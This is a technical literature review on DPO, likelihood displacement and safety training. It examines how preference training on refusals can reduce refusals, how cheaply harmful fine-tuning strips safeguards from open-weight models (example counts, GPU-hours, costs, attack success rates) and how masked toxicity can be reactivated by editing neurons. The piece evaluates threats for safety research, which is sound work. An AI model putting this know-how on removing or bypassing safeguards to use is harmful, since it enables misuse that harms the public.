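Longer answers produce a hidden embedding at every position, and the theory then depends on how those embeddings line up. The researchers condensed this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$
\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 ,
$$

where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. To get from theorem to score, the researchers replaced a set of varying coefficients with 1, although on average only about 69% of those coefficients were even positive.

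The simplification predicted displacement in tests. The researchers ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by CHES score, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each. In every model, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen answers became more probable in the lowest-scoring group and much less probable in the highest. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

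### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tried to make two already aligned chat models refuse more. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model itself. They used an automatic judge to label the answers. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer; otherwise, they used a reward model to choose. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

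| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on unseen prompts were similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. Most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", but training shifted probability to compliant answers. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

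The researchers compared three remedies. The figures below are changes in the average log probability of the chosen answers, where a negative number means displacement.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
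| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the imitation term |

In the last row, the filtered pairs still produced displacement, nearly as much as the full set for Gemma, but refusals increased. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe, and it matters more which answers gain the lost probability.

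Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, offer further evidence of this. They applied DPO with a public safety dataset to models from eight families. The likelihood of the chosen answers fell markedly in Gemma 2, the only model for which they plot it. But averaged over all the models, DPO was among the best methods at reducing harmful answers, and its main side effects were that models refused harmless requests and wrote less well.

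### When the refusal is the rejected answer

None of these experiments trained a model on reversed pairs, so applying their results to reversed pairs is partly inference. A reversed pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, which usually differ widely in meaning. The human-labeled pairs in the table above had the same contrast, and their chosen answers became more probable. This suggests that training on reversed pairs should not cause the severe displacement seen with two refusals, and that the harmful answer should also become more probable. The evidence is weak because the human-labeled pairs had the refusal as the chosen answer, and the researchers trained on them with smaller steps than on the original pairs.

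Swapping the labels also changes the CHES score, because the score subtracts a term that depends on the chosen answer. The researchers noticed that pairs tend to score high when the rejected answer is longer and low when the chosen answer is longer. Refusals are often a sentence or two, while compliant answers often run to a page, so judging by the unadjusted score, reversing a typical safety pair should make displacement less likely. None of these studies has tested this.

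Even if training makes the harmful answer more likely, it may remain far too improbable for the model to write it. The next most likely opening then replaces the refusal, and it may be another refusal in different words. However, training against one refusal may also make similar refusals less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a single training step on one pair and found that answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability, while the probability of unrelated answers barely changed. If the same holds for rejected answers, training against one refusal also lowers the probability of many others like it.

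Suppressing refusals could also shift probability to evasive replies or broken text. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that Llama 3.1 degenerated under DPO when they set beta very low, so badly that its attack success rate no longer measured safety. With reversed pairs, a sharp drop in the refusal rate could similarly overstate how much harmful help the model now gives.

### Layer-by-layer readings of Gemma 2

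Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the difference between suppression and replacement inside a model. This technique converts the activations at an intermediate layer into tokens as though that layer were the last, which gives a rough picture of which words are most likely at each stage of the model's computation. They gave Gemma 2 the same harmful question before training and after training on either harmful pairs or harmful answers.

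| Version of Gemma 2 | What the later layers decoded to |
|---|---|
| Original | Words of apology, consistently from layer 27 to layer 42 |
| SFT with LoRA | Much the same words of apology |
| DPO | Hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", with no harmful content |
| ORPO | Words for the harmful act itself, from layer 30 onward |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO weakened the refusal without steering the model to an unsafe answer, while ORPO replaced the refusal. They attribute the difference to ORPO's imitation term, which guides the model token by token on what to write instead of a refusal. They argue that DPO provides no such guidance.

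This explanation fits the pattern across methods. SFT with LoRA, which uses only imitation, left Gemma 2's apology in place. DPO, which uses only comparison, removed the apology but did not replace it with anything harmful. ORPO, which combines imitation and comparison, replaced the apology with harmful content. The explanation also fits the trained models' behavior, since ORPO was the only method that made Gemma 2 substantially unsafe.

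The claim that DPO lacks token-level guidance is too strong, because DPO's gradient does raise the chosen answer's probability token by token, in the same direction as imitation. This push is weak because beta scales it, and it fades as the margin grows. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that an imitation term added to DPO at commonly used settings pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO itself does. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's push toward chosen answers from its push away from rejected ones, and found that the first accounted for most of the model's movement toward its target. The difference between DPO and ORPO may therefore be one of degree, but settling that would take a test that changes only the imitation term.

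A logit lens reading from one question can illustrate Zhang and colleagues' explanation but can't establish it. Another question might give different results, particularly in a category of harm where Gemma 2 refuses less firmly. The decoded words are also ambiguous. "Sure" may belong to "not sure", as the researchers read it, but it is also a common first word of a compliant answer. Words for a harmful act might reflect the topic of the question as much as a tendency to help with it. The logit lens is also purely observational, so the researchers' description of a "rigid rejection circuit" goes beyond what they measured. To show that the apology in the later layers causes the refusal, they would have to change those activations and see whether the answer changes.

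### A near-perfect training score with no change in behavior

Training figures can be a poor guide to a model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a failed DPO attempt on the first generation of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The pairs were correctly labeled, with refusals as the chosen answers, and the model learned to rank them, reaching an average margin of 1.03. It still refused none of 16 harmful requests held out from training.

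The paper calls this margin perfect, but only the ranking accuracy was close to its maximum. At a margin of 1.03, the loss on a pair is still 0.31, compared with 0.69 at the start. The chosen answers' implicit reward rose by 0.85, which at the paper's beta makes a typical refusal about 4,900 times as probable as before, so likelihood displacement is not the explanation either.

An increase of that size can have no visible effect if the refusal was improbable enough to begin with, or if the gain is in the wrong tokens. During training, the model scores each token of a refusal given the tokens before it. If each of the last 29 tokens of a 30-token refusal becomes 1.34 times as probable and the first doesn't change, the whole refusal becomes about 4,900 times as probable. The model would then be much better at finishing refusals but no more likely to start one. The researchers also point to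 the first token as the decision that training metrics don't capture, although they do not report how the gain was distributed.

The paper suggests two causes, one of which is the small dataset. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because a later attempt with about 28,400 pairs from another source also failed to make the second-generation model safe. SFT on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers did work, raising the refusal rate on 218 unseen requests from 1–3% to 97.2%. The SFT and DPO data differed, so this was not a controlled comparison of the two methods.

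According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), DPO on safety pairs also taught a small model to refuse unsafe requests when the chosen refusals were ones the model had written itself under instruction. Training on refusals written by people, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too often and lose other skills.

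## How little data and computing it takes

Removing a model's safety training requires access to the model, suitable examples, and a training run. Published estimates of the resources needed usually cover only the training run, and most concern imitation (SFT) rather than DPO. Zhang and colleagues used both methods on the same models with the same harmful questions, so their results are the best starting point.

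### Six training methods on four models

The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2, all open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training set had 390 examples, 30 for each of 13 categories of harm. Each example had a harmful question, a harmful answer that complied with it, and a refusal. SFT used only the question and the harmful answer. DPO and ORPO also used the refusal as the rejected answer, so these were harmful pairs rather than reversed ones.

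Four of the six methods were forms of SFT that differ in what they add to the frozen model. Besides LoRA, Zhang and colleagues tried QLoRA, which compresses the frozen model to save memory, AdaLoRA, which puts more of the added weights where they matter most, and IA3, which only learns to turn some internal signals up or down. The other two methods were DPO and ORPO, both run with LoRA. In a follow-up, they tried SFT on all of a model's weights. The table shows the percentage of the 1,900 test questions on which at least two of the three judges rated the answer unsafe.

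| Training | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 29 |
| SFT with LoRA | 74 | 78 | 75 | 9 | 59 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 68 | 76 | 64 | 11 | 55 |
| SFT with AdaLoRA | 76 | 73 | 49 | 2 | 50 |
| SFT with IA3 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| DPO | 41 | 60 | 43 | 23 | 42 |
| ORPO | 76 | 77 | 69 | 80 | 75 |
| SFT on all weights | 74 | 79 | 80 | 51 | 71 |

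ORPO removed the most safety on average, but only because of its result on Gemma 2. On the other three models, SFT with LoRA averaged 76% and ORPO 74%. Gemma 2 largely resisted the other five methods, and even SFT on all its weights reached only 51%. ORPO reached 80% while changing less than 1% as many weights, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the difference.

The original safeguards had little effect on the models' behavior after training. Before training, Mistral gave many unsafe answers about fraud and malware, while Gemma 2 gave almost none on any topic. After SFT with LoRA, Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4 had nearly the same pattern of unsafe answers across categories, with high rates for illegal activity and physical harm and low rates for legal and health advice.

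That pattern seems to come from the training examples. Zhang and colleagues' second dataset, the 100 published examples, left financial advice about as safe as it was before training, while the first had made it less safe. Both datasets contained examples of financial advice. The average unsafety score across the six methods was also lower with the second dataset, at 44% instead of 52%. ORPO again did the most damage, averaging 61%, and was again the only method to affect Gemma 2 strongly, raising its score from 2% to 54%.

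### Two accounts of DPO in the same paper

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about how effective DPO is. In their main findings, they place it in a second tier behind ORPO, with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and in an appendix they report average scores of 48% to 59% for this tier. But in their analysis of dataset size, they group DPO with IA3 and call both "largely ineffective", regardless of the number of examples.

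The model-by-model scores don't fully support either account. DPO averages 42%, which is below the range given for the second tier. That is 13 percentage points above the untrained models' average, compared with 7 points for IA3 and at least 21 for the three LoRA variants. Leaving out Gemma 2 might explain the discrepancy, because DPO then averages 48%, the bottom of the range. But the top of the range, LoRA's 59%, includes Gemma 2.

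"Largely ineffective" is a fair description of DPO on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, where it raised the share of unsafe answers by 6 or 7 percentage points. It is less fair for GLM-4, where the share rose by 18 points, and for Gemma 2, where it rose from 2% to 23%. DPO did more damage to Gemma 2 than any of the four adapter-based forms of SFT, the most damaging of which reached 11%. Most of Gemma 2's answers were still safe, which fits the hesitation that the logit lens showed after DPO.

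DPO and SFT are also harder to compare than DPO and ORPO, because DPO and ORPO shared their main training settings while SFT used different ones. The researchers mostly kept their software's default settings, so a better-tuned DPO run might have done more damage.

### Thirteen examples

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 1 to 30 per category. With one example per category, 13 in total, SFT with LoRA already made most of the models much less safe. The paper's summary lists Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 as the affected models, while its detailed analysis includes every model except Gemma 2. The two accounts differ only on Mistral, which had less safety to lose because it answered more than half of the harmful questions before this training.

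The scores for SFT with LoRA leveled off at about five examples per category. ORPO needed more examples but ended higher. DPO's scores stayed low throughout, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its weak results, at least up to 390 examples.

Larger models do not seem to need many more examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested ways of removing safeguards from 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, then ran a smaller trial on two larger ones. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. After SFT with LoRA on 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. They did not test DPO as an attack.

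These numbers include only the examples in the final training run, not any that the researchers wrote and discarded or the requests needed to check whether the training had worked.

### DPO and SFT with the same harmful answers

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and SFT on Llama 3 8B, using 64 harmful prompts and the same harmful answers for both. For DPO, the researchers marked those answers as better than refusals. Attack success rose from about 2% to 42% after DPO and to 84% after SFT. The researchers reported that the DPO model often repeated the harmful request instead of giving a substantive answer.

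DPO's figure of 42% is not comparable to its average in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which is also 42%, because Liu and colleagues used different test questions and counted an answer only if the judge gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 35% of harmful questions unsafely in Zhang and colleagues' test but had an attack success rate of about 6% in Liu and colleagues' test. DPO therefore increased harmful answers much more in Liu and colleagues' test (by 40 points on Llama 3) than in Zhang and colleagues' (by 6 points on Llama 3.1), although SFT clearly increased them more than DPO in both.

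Liu and colleagues mainly studied a different training method and used DPO and SFT as baselines. Researchers often tune baselines less than their own method, so the 42% may understate what DPO can do.

An earlier comparison of SFT and DPO had mixed results. In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes each of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 on the same collection of harmful answers, once with each method. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they searched for suitable settings for each method. They called the DPO version "reverse" preference optimization, but it too used harmful pairs, not a developer's safety pairs with the labels swapped. The table gives the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests that was not in the training data, and a conversation score out of 10, where higher means more helpful.

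| Model | Attack success: before | After SFT | After DPO | Conversation score: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 74% | 9% | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 4% | 72% | 80% | 5.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 4% | 76% | 59% | 6.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

DPO had no measurable effect on the smaller Llama 2 model but did more damage than SFT to the smaller Baichuan 2 model on all four sets of harmful requests. Yi and colleagues suspect that the settings they chose for Llama 2 kept it closer to its reference model.

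DPO mostly broke the larger Llama 2 model. Its conversation score fell from 7.0 to 1.8, and on two other sets of harmful requests its attack success rate fell below that of the original model, in one case from 29% to 9%. These rates probably fell because a model that can barely hold a conversation also fulfills few harmful requests, not because the model had become safer.

The three studies compared DPO with SFT on nine models. SFT removed more safety on seven of them, and DPO removed more on Gemma 2 and the smaller Baichuan 2. This count uses the results for SFT with LoRA from Zhang and colleagues' tests. All nine models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and several are from 2023, so the count is weak evidence about today's largest models.

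### The price of a training run

Researchers usually measure computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the processors used to train language models. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected figures from five earlier papers on harmful fine-tuning and added their own. The runs, none of which used DPO, took between 0.4 and 1.8 GPU-hours.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take to avoid the safety training altogether, by starting from a base model and teaching it to follow instructions. Published projects of that kind took 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, which the researchers calculated was about 270 to 1,400 times as much as a harmful fine-tuning run. The ratio is rough, because the runs used different kinds of GPU and the researchers divided by the longest of the harmful runs, but the gap is so large that these details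 hardly matter. It also helps explain why someone would remove the safeguards from a finished chat model instead of building one without them, since the developer has already done the training that takes the most computing.

Removing safety training can take far less computing than adding it. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), the researchers' own safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and the harmful fine-tuning that followed took about three minutes. If both used the same eight GPUs, the safety training took about 200 times as much computing (80 GPU-hours against 0.4). This ratio depends on how much data the researchers chose for each stage, so it is an example rather than a general figure.

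GPU rental prices vary widely. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a cloud price of $14.21 per hour for Nvidia's B200, a high-end data-center GPU. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented consumer graphics cards, or about 81 cents an hour. The longest run in Feng and colleagues' comparison would cost about $26 at the higher price and about $1.50 at the lower one, although consumer cards are slower and have less memory, so the job would take longer or might not fit.

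The cost of a single run is the total cost only if the first attempt works. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack to find the worst that an attacker could achieve. At the higher price, one run of 1.8 GPU-hours costs $26 and 40 would cost about $1,000, which a determined individual could still afford.

DPO costs more to run than SFT because it has to process two answers for every prompt and needs the reference model's probabilities for both. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, DPO was the slowest of the six methods, while ORPO took only slightly longer than SFT. But with a few hundred short examples, the extra cost is small in absolute terms. Even if a DPO run took ten times as long as the longest run in Feng and colleagues' comparison, it would cost about $260 at the higher price.

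### Examples and access

Harmful answers are harder to get than GPU time, because a safety-trained model normally won't write them. Liu and colleagues say that obtaining them takes significant effort and raises ethical concerns, and Zhang and colleagues checked theirs by hand. None of these papers quantifies that work, but the total effort is modest if SFT needs only a few dozen examples.

DPO needs at least as much text as SFT, since every harmful answer must be paired with a refusal or a safer answer. A safety dataset already contains both answers, so reversing its pairs could save the work of writing harmful ones. SFT would save the same work, because it could train on the harmful answers alone.

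Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but customers can train a closed one only through its provider, which can make access the main obstacle. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so someone who uses the best open models gives up little capability.

The costs in the preceding paragraphs also leave out the original training, which the developer paid for and which gave the model its knowledge and writing ability. If the stripped model keeps those abilities, an attacker saves more than any comparison of fine-tuning runs suggests.

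### What the models could still do

Zhang and colleagues' models mostly kept their general abilities. The researchers gave every model four standard tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. The average score was 74.7 before training, 75.7 after DPO and 73.6 after ORPO. SFT with LoRA lowered it to 68.5, partly because Llama 3.1 stopped following the required answer format. More than a fifth of its answers on the reading test were in the wrong format, so they counted as wrong whether or not their content was correct.

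The rise in scores after DPO is probably noise, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing safety training may restore abilities that the training had restricted. About 95% of the gain comes from the mathematics test. Every reported score on that test is a multiple of 1/64, so each model probably answered only 64 questions. If so, the gain on that test is ten more correct answers across all four models, eight of them from Mistral. DPO also changed the models' behavior less than most of the other methods did, so it is unsurprising that the models kept their abilities.

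ORPO's one-point loss is about as large as DPO's gain but is more likely to be real, because it comes from the other three tests and mainly from Mistral and Gemma 2. The loss is still small compared with the rise in Gemma 2's unsafe answers from 2% to 80%.

Careless training can destroy a model's abilities along with its safeguards. The most harmful version of Qwen 3 8B that Hossain and colleagues found scored 18% on a knowledge test, down from 59%. Such a model rarely refuses, but its answers are much less likely to be useful. The researchers therefore counted only attacks that reduced the knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Under that rule, at least one attack still brought each of the 21 models above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, so models can lose their safeguards without losing much else.

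General tests also don't directly measure how much harm a model could help someone do. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, weakened the refusals of six models using two methods, neither of which was DPO, and then tested how well they could help with attacks. One method reduced refusals in all six models, but three of them became less helpful on a set of cyberattack requests, one by only a fraction of a point. In the clearest example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reasoning model, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 81% to 35%, but the success rate on the cyberattack requests also fell, from 80% to 60%.

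The same method lowered the six models' scores on general tests by an average of 13% and made them much more likely to add details that were not in a text they were summarizing. A model that invents details may be willing to help with a harmful task and still get it wrong. Halloran concludes that fewer refusals are "necessary but not sufficient" for harmful capability. The second method left the models' abilities largely intact, so weakening refusals does not always cause this loss.

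An attack success rate is therefore only a partial measure of how dangerous a model is. A judge can usually tell whether a reply goes along with a request, but has much more trouble telling whether the instructions in it would work. Small models may also lack the knowledge for the most dangerous tasks, even when they don't refuse. The nine models in the DPO comparisons are all small by current standards, and none of the comparisons tested whether a person could carry out a harmful task better with the trained model's help.

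### Is DPO the cheap option?

In absolute terms, training a downloaded model with DPO on harmful pairs is cheap. A few hundred examples and a few hours on one GPU are enough to run it, and even a long series of failed attempts would cost far less than building a comparable chat model. The result is uncertain, however. In the published tests on open models, it ranged from no change (Llama 2 7B) to an attack success rate of 80% (Baichuan 2 7B), and in one case the model broke. No study here priced or tested truly reversed pairs on refusals, so the claim that reversing a developer's own safety data would be cheap rests on the computation being the same.

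DPO takes longer to run than imitation (SFT) and needs a second answer for every prompt, and on most of the models tested it removed less safety from the same harmful material. Its one apparent advantage in Zhang and colleagues' tests was that it preserved general ability better, but Yi and colleagues' DPO models had lower conversation scores than their SFT models in three cases out of four. DPO is still worth studying as a threat because it sometimes removes more safety than imitation, as it did on Gemma 2 and the smaller Baichuan 2. The evidence gives no reason to expect DPO to save money for someone who only wants to remove refusals from a typical small open model.

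## Safety as a small offset that leaves the harmful ability in place

A few dozen harmful examples can undo safety training that used far more data, and the model usually keeps most of its general abilities. One explanation is that safety training leaves the ability to write harmful text intact and only teaches the model an offset, a small shift in its internal activations that steers it away from the harmful behavior. Canceling this shift would bring the behavior back. The idea comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, before and after DPO. Later work has revised their account considerably, and most of the evidence concerns toxic language rather than refusals.

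### The residual stream and the feed-forward layers

Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token they have read. In GPT-2 medium, according to Lee and colleagues, the stream has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers, each of which adds to it. Within a layer, components called attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model scores the possible next tokens by comparing the stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary.

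What a feed-forward layer adds to the stream $x$ is a weighted sum (leaving out bias terms):

$$
\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i} g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .
$$

Each $k_i$ is a key vector and each $v_i$ is a value vector. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such pairs, called neurons, in each layer. The key determines when a neuron is active, and the value is what the neuron adds to the stream. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or nearly zero.

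For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, $(2, 1)$, and a neuron has the key $(1, 0)$ and a value vector that makes insults more likely. The product of key and stream is 2, and $g$ turns it into 1.95, so the layer adds almost twice the value vector. If earlier layers had shifted the stream to $(0.3, 1)$, the product would be 0.3 and the activation 0.19. The layer would then add only a tenth as much of the value vector, even though the key and value vector were unchanged.

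### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues first located the neurons that promote toxic language. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, on about 560,000 comments labeled toxic or nontoxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction in the stream, so they could search for the value vectors that point in the most similar direction. Several of these vectors promote a recognizable group of words, such as swear words or insults about someone's intelligence. Subtracting one of them from the stream in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which shows that such vectors affect what the model writes.

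The researchers then applied DPO using pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with the nontoxic continuation as the chosen answer. The toxicity score fell to 0.208 on 1,199 provocative openings, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The weights hardly moved. Every weight vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. However, the toxic value vectors were now much less active.

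Lee and colleagues looked at the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer that contains one of the most toxic value vectors. DPO had shifted the stream there in a similar direction across prompts. They traced the shift to tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers, most of which belong to neurons that are inactive on a given prompt. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation rather than zero, so it still adds a small negative multiple of its value vector to the stream. Accordingly, most of the value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the overall shift. Each neuron contributes very little, but the contributions add up across the 77,824 neurons in the 19 earlier layers.

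Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalizes moving away from the reference model. They did not test this by varying the penalty, and a short training run would also leave the weights close to where they started.

### Bringing the toxicity back

To check whether the DPO-trained model could still produce toxic text, the researchers enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text did not get worse. They conclude that DPO had taught the model to bypass the regions of the stream that trigger toxic output, but had not removed its ability to produce that output.

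"Bypass" is probably too strong a word. Multiplying a key by a positive number cannot change the sign of its product with the stream, so under the paper's formula the regions do not move. In the two-number example, the offset reduced the product to 0.3, and a key five times as long would raise the product to 1.5 and the activation from 0.19 to 1.40. If the offset had instead pushed the product down to −1, a longer key would have made it more negative. Unless the omitted bias terms matter a great deal, the edit worked because the stream still entered the toxic regions after DPO, only less deeply.

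The experiment's design may also have favored a simple offset. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to produce the toxic continuations and to find the toxic neurons, so the two answers in each pair differed along a direction they had already identified. Pairs written by people would probably differ in more ways.

The published version of the paper adds Llama 2 7B, where the results were less clear. Its feed-forward layers have gates, which multiply each neuron's activation and can switch it off. DPO turned down the toxic neurons partly through these gates, and the researchers did not find the pattern of small opposing shifts that they had seen in GPT-2. DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. Reopening eight gates raised it to 0.217, and a different edit raised it to 0.244. The edits restored between a third and a half of the lost toxicity, compared with all of it in GPT-2.

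### A revision across four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied label flips, and Lee is a co-author.) They used activation patching, which copies selected activations from one model into another to see what those activations cause. In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and measured how far toxicity fell. If DPO worked by lowering those neurons' activations, the patch should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

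| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect reproduced | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Toxicity with four large groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
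| Share of DPO's effect reproduced | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

These scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so the GPT-2 figures cannot be compared with Lee and colleagues'. Within the study, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama or Gemma.

The rest comes from small changes throughout the network. DPO tended to lower the activations of neurons whose value vectors point toward toxicity and raise those of neurons whose value vectors point away from it, whether the activations were initially positive or negative. The two vector directions and two activation signs give the four groups in the table. Lee and colleagues had considered only toxic vectors with positive activations.

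In the last row, patching reproduced DPO's effect or exceeded it, which is unsurprising given how Yang and colleagues chose the neurons. They included a neuron in the four groups only if DPO had reduced what it adds in the toxic direction, and 52% to 58% of all neurons met that condition. The remaining neurons moved the other way, and the patched models left those changes out. The negative result about the toxic neurons is stronger than this one.

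A further experiment avoided this selection problem. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1%, without using any information from the DPO-trained models. They lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point toward toxicity and raised those of neurons whose vectors point away from it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to the reduction in toxicity that DPO produces, although the edited models reproduced Wikipedia passages less accurately than the DPO-trained ones.

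The revision also changes how to interpret Lee and colleagues' reactivation test. In GPT-2, amplifying seven toxic neurons restores all the toxicity, but quieting 256 of them explains only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The amplified neurons must therefore have overpowered DPO's other changes, which were still in place. The test shows that the model can still produce toxic text, but it does not show that amplifying the neurons undid what DPO taught.

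Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in a model might expose them, but they did not try such disruptions. A shift spread over half the neurons could instead be harder to cancel by editing only a few. This matters less for someone who retrains the model, since training can adjust all the neurons at once.

### Preference training as steering

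Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. If DPO produces the same offset for every prompt, then preference training amounts to steering. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO does produce such an offset, and there is a short derivation for the case of a single next token.

Let $h$ be the residual stream after the last layer (the hidden embedding in the account of likelihood displacement) and $W_y$ the vector of token $y$. The log probability of that token is

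$$
\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle h, W_y \rangle - \log Z(x),
$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes all the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on which token is being scored, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

$$
\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle h, v \rangle, \qquad v = W_w - W_l .
$$

The DPO loss depends on the model only through this difference, so its gradient with respect to $h$ always lies along $v$, and a reversed pair moves $h$ in the opposite direction from an ordinary pair. Adding $c\,v$ to $h$ raises the log-odds of the chosen token by $c\lVert v\rVert^2$ on every prompt. For example, if $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

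*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reproduces this derivation and points out its limits. For whole answers, it holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the preceding text is different for each answer, so the two streams differ and the sums no longer cancel. The vector $v$ also depends on the two tokens, which vary from pair to pair, so a common direction requires the additional assumption that the vectors from different pairs roughly agree. Safety pairs may fit this assumption better than most preference data, since refusals tend to begin alike.

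The derivation gives the direction in which the loss would push the residual stream if the stream could move freely. But DPO moves the stream only by changing the weights, so the weights determine how far it actually moves and what happens on prompts outside the training data.

Raina and colleagues measured how DPO on general preference data shifted the final stream of Llama 2 7B on a set of new prompts, then averaged the shifts. Individual shifts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the trained model's stream, the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

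The first result is good evidence of a common direction, although even at a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of a shift outside that direction is about a third of the shift's length. The second result adds little because, if nearly all the shifts resemble their average, subtracting the average returns the stream close to its original position, and the unchanged output layer must then produce the original behavior. Raina and colleagues also treat the average shift and the difference between two token vectors as the same thing, but their measurements do not establish this. A comparison with fine-tuning on neutral text would show whether the common direction is related to preferences.

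As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity probe's direction from the last layer's stream, at a strength that kept the text readable. This achieved 50% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Mistral, 63% in Llama, 70% in GPT-2 and 94% in Gemma. Subtracting a single direction can thus achieve much of DPO's effect, but usually not all of it. The probe's direction may not have been the best one to subtract, and in GPT-2 they found signs that toxicity has several directions. Some neurons pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

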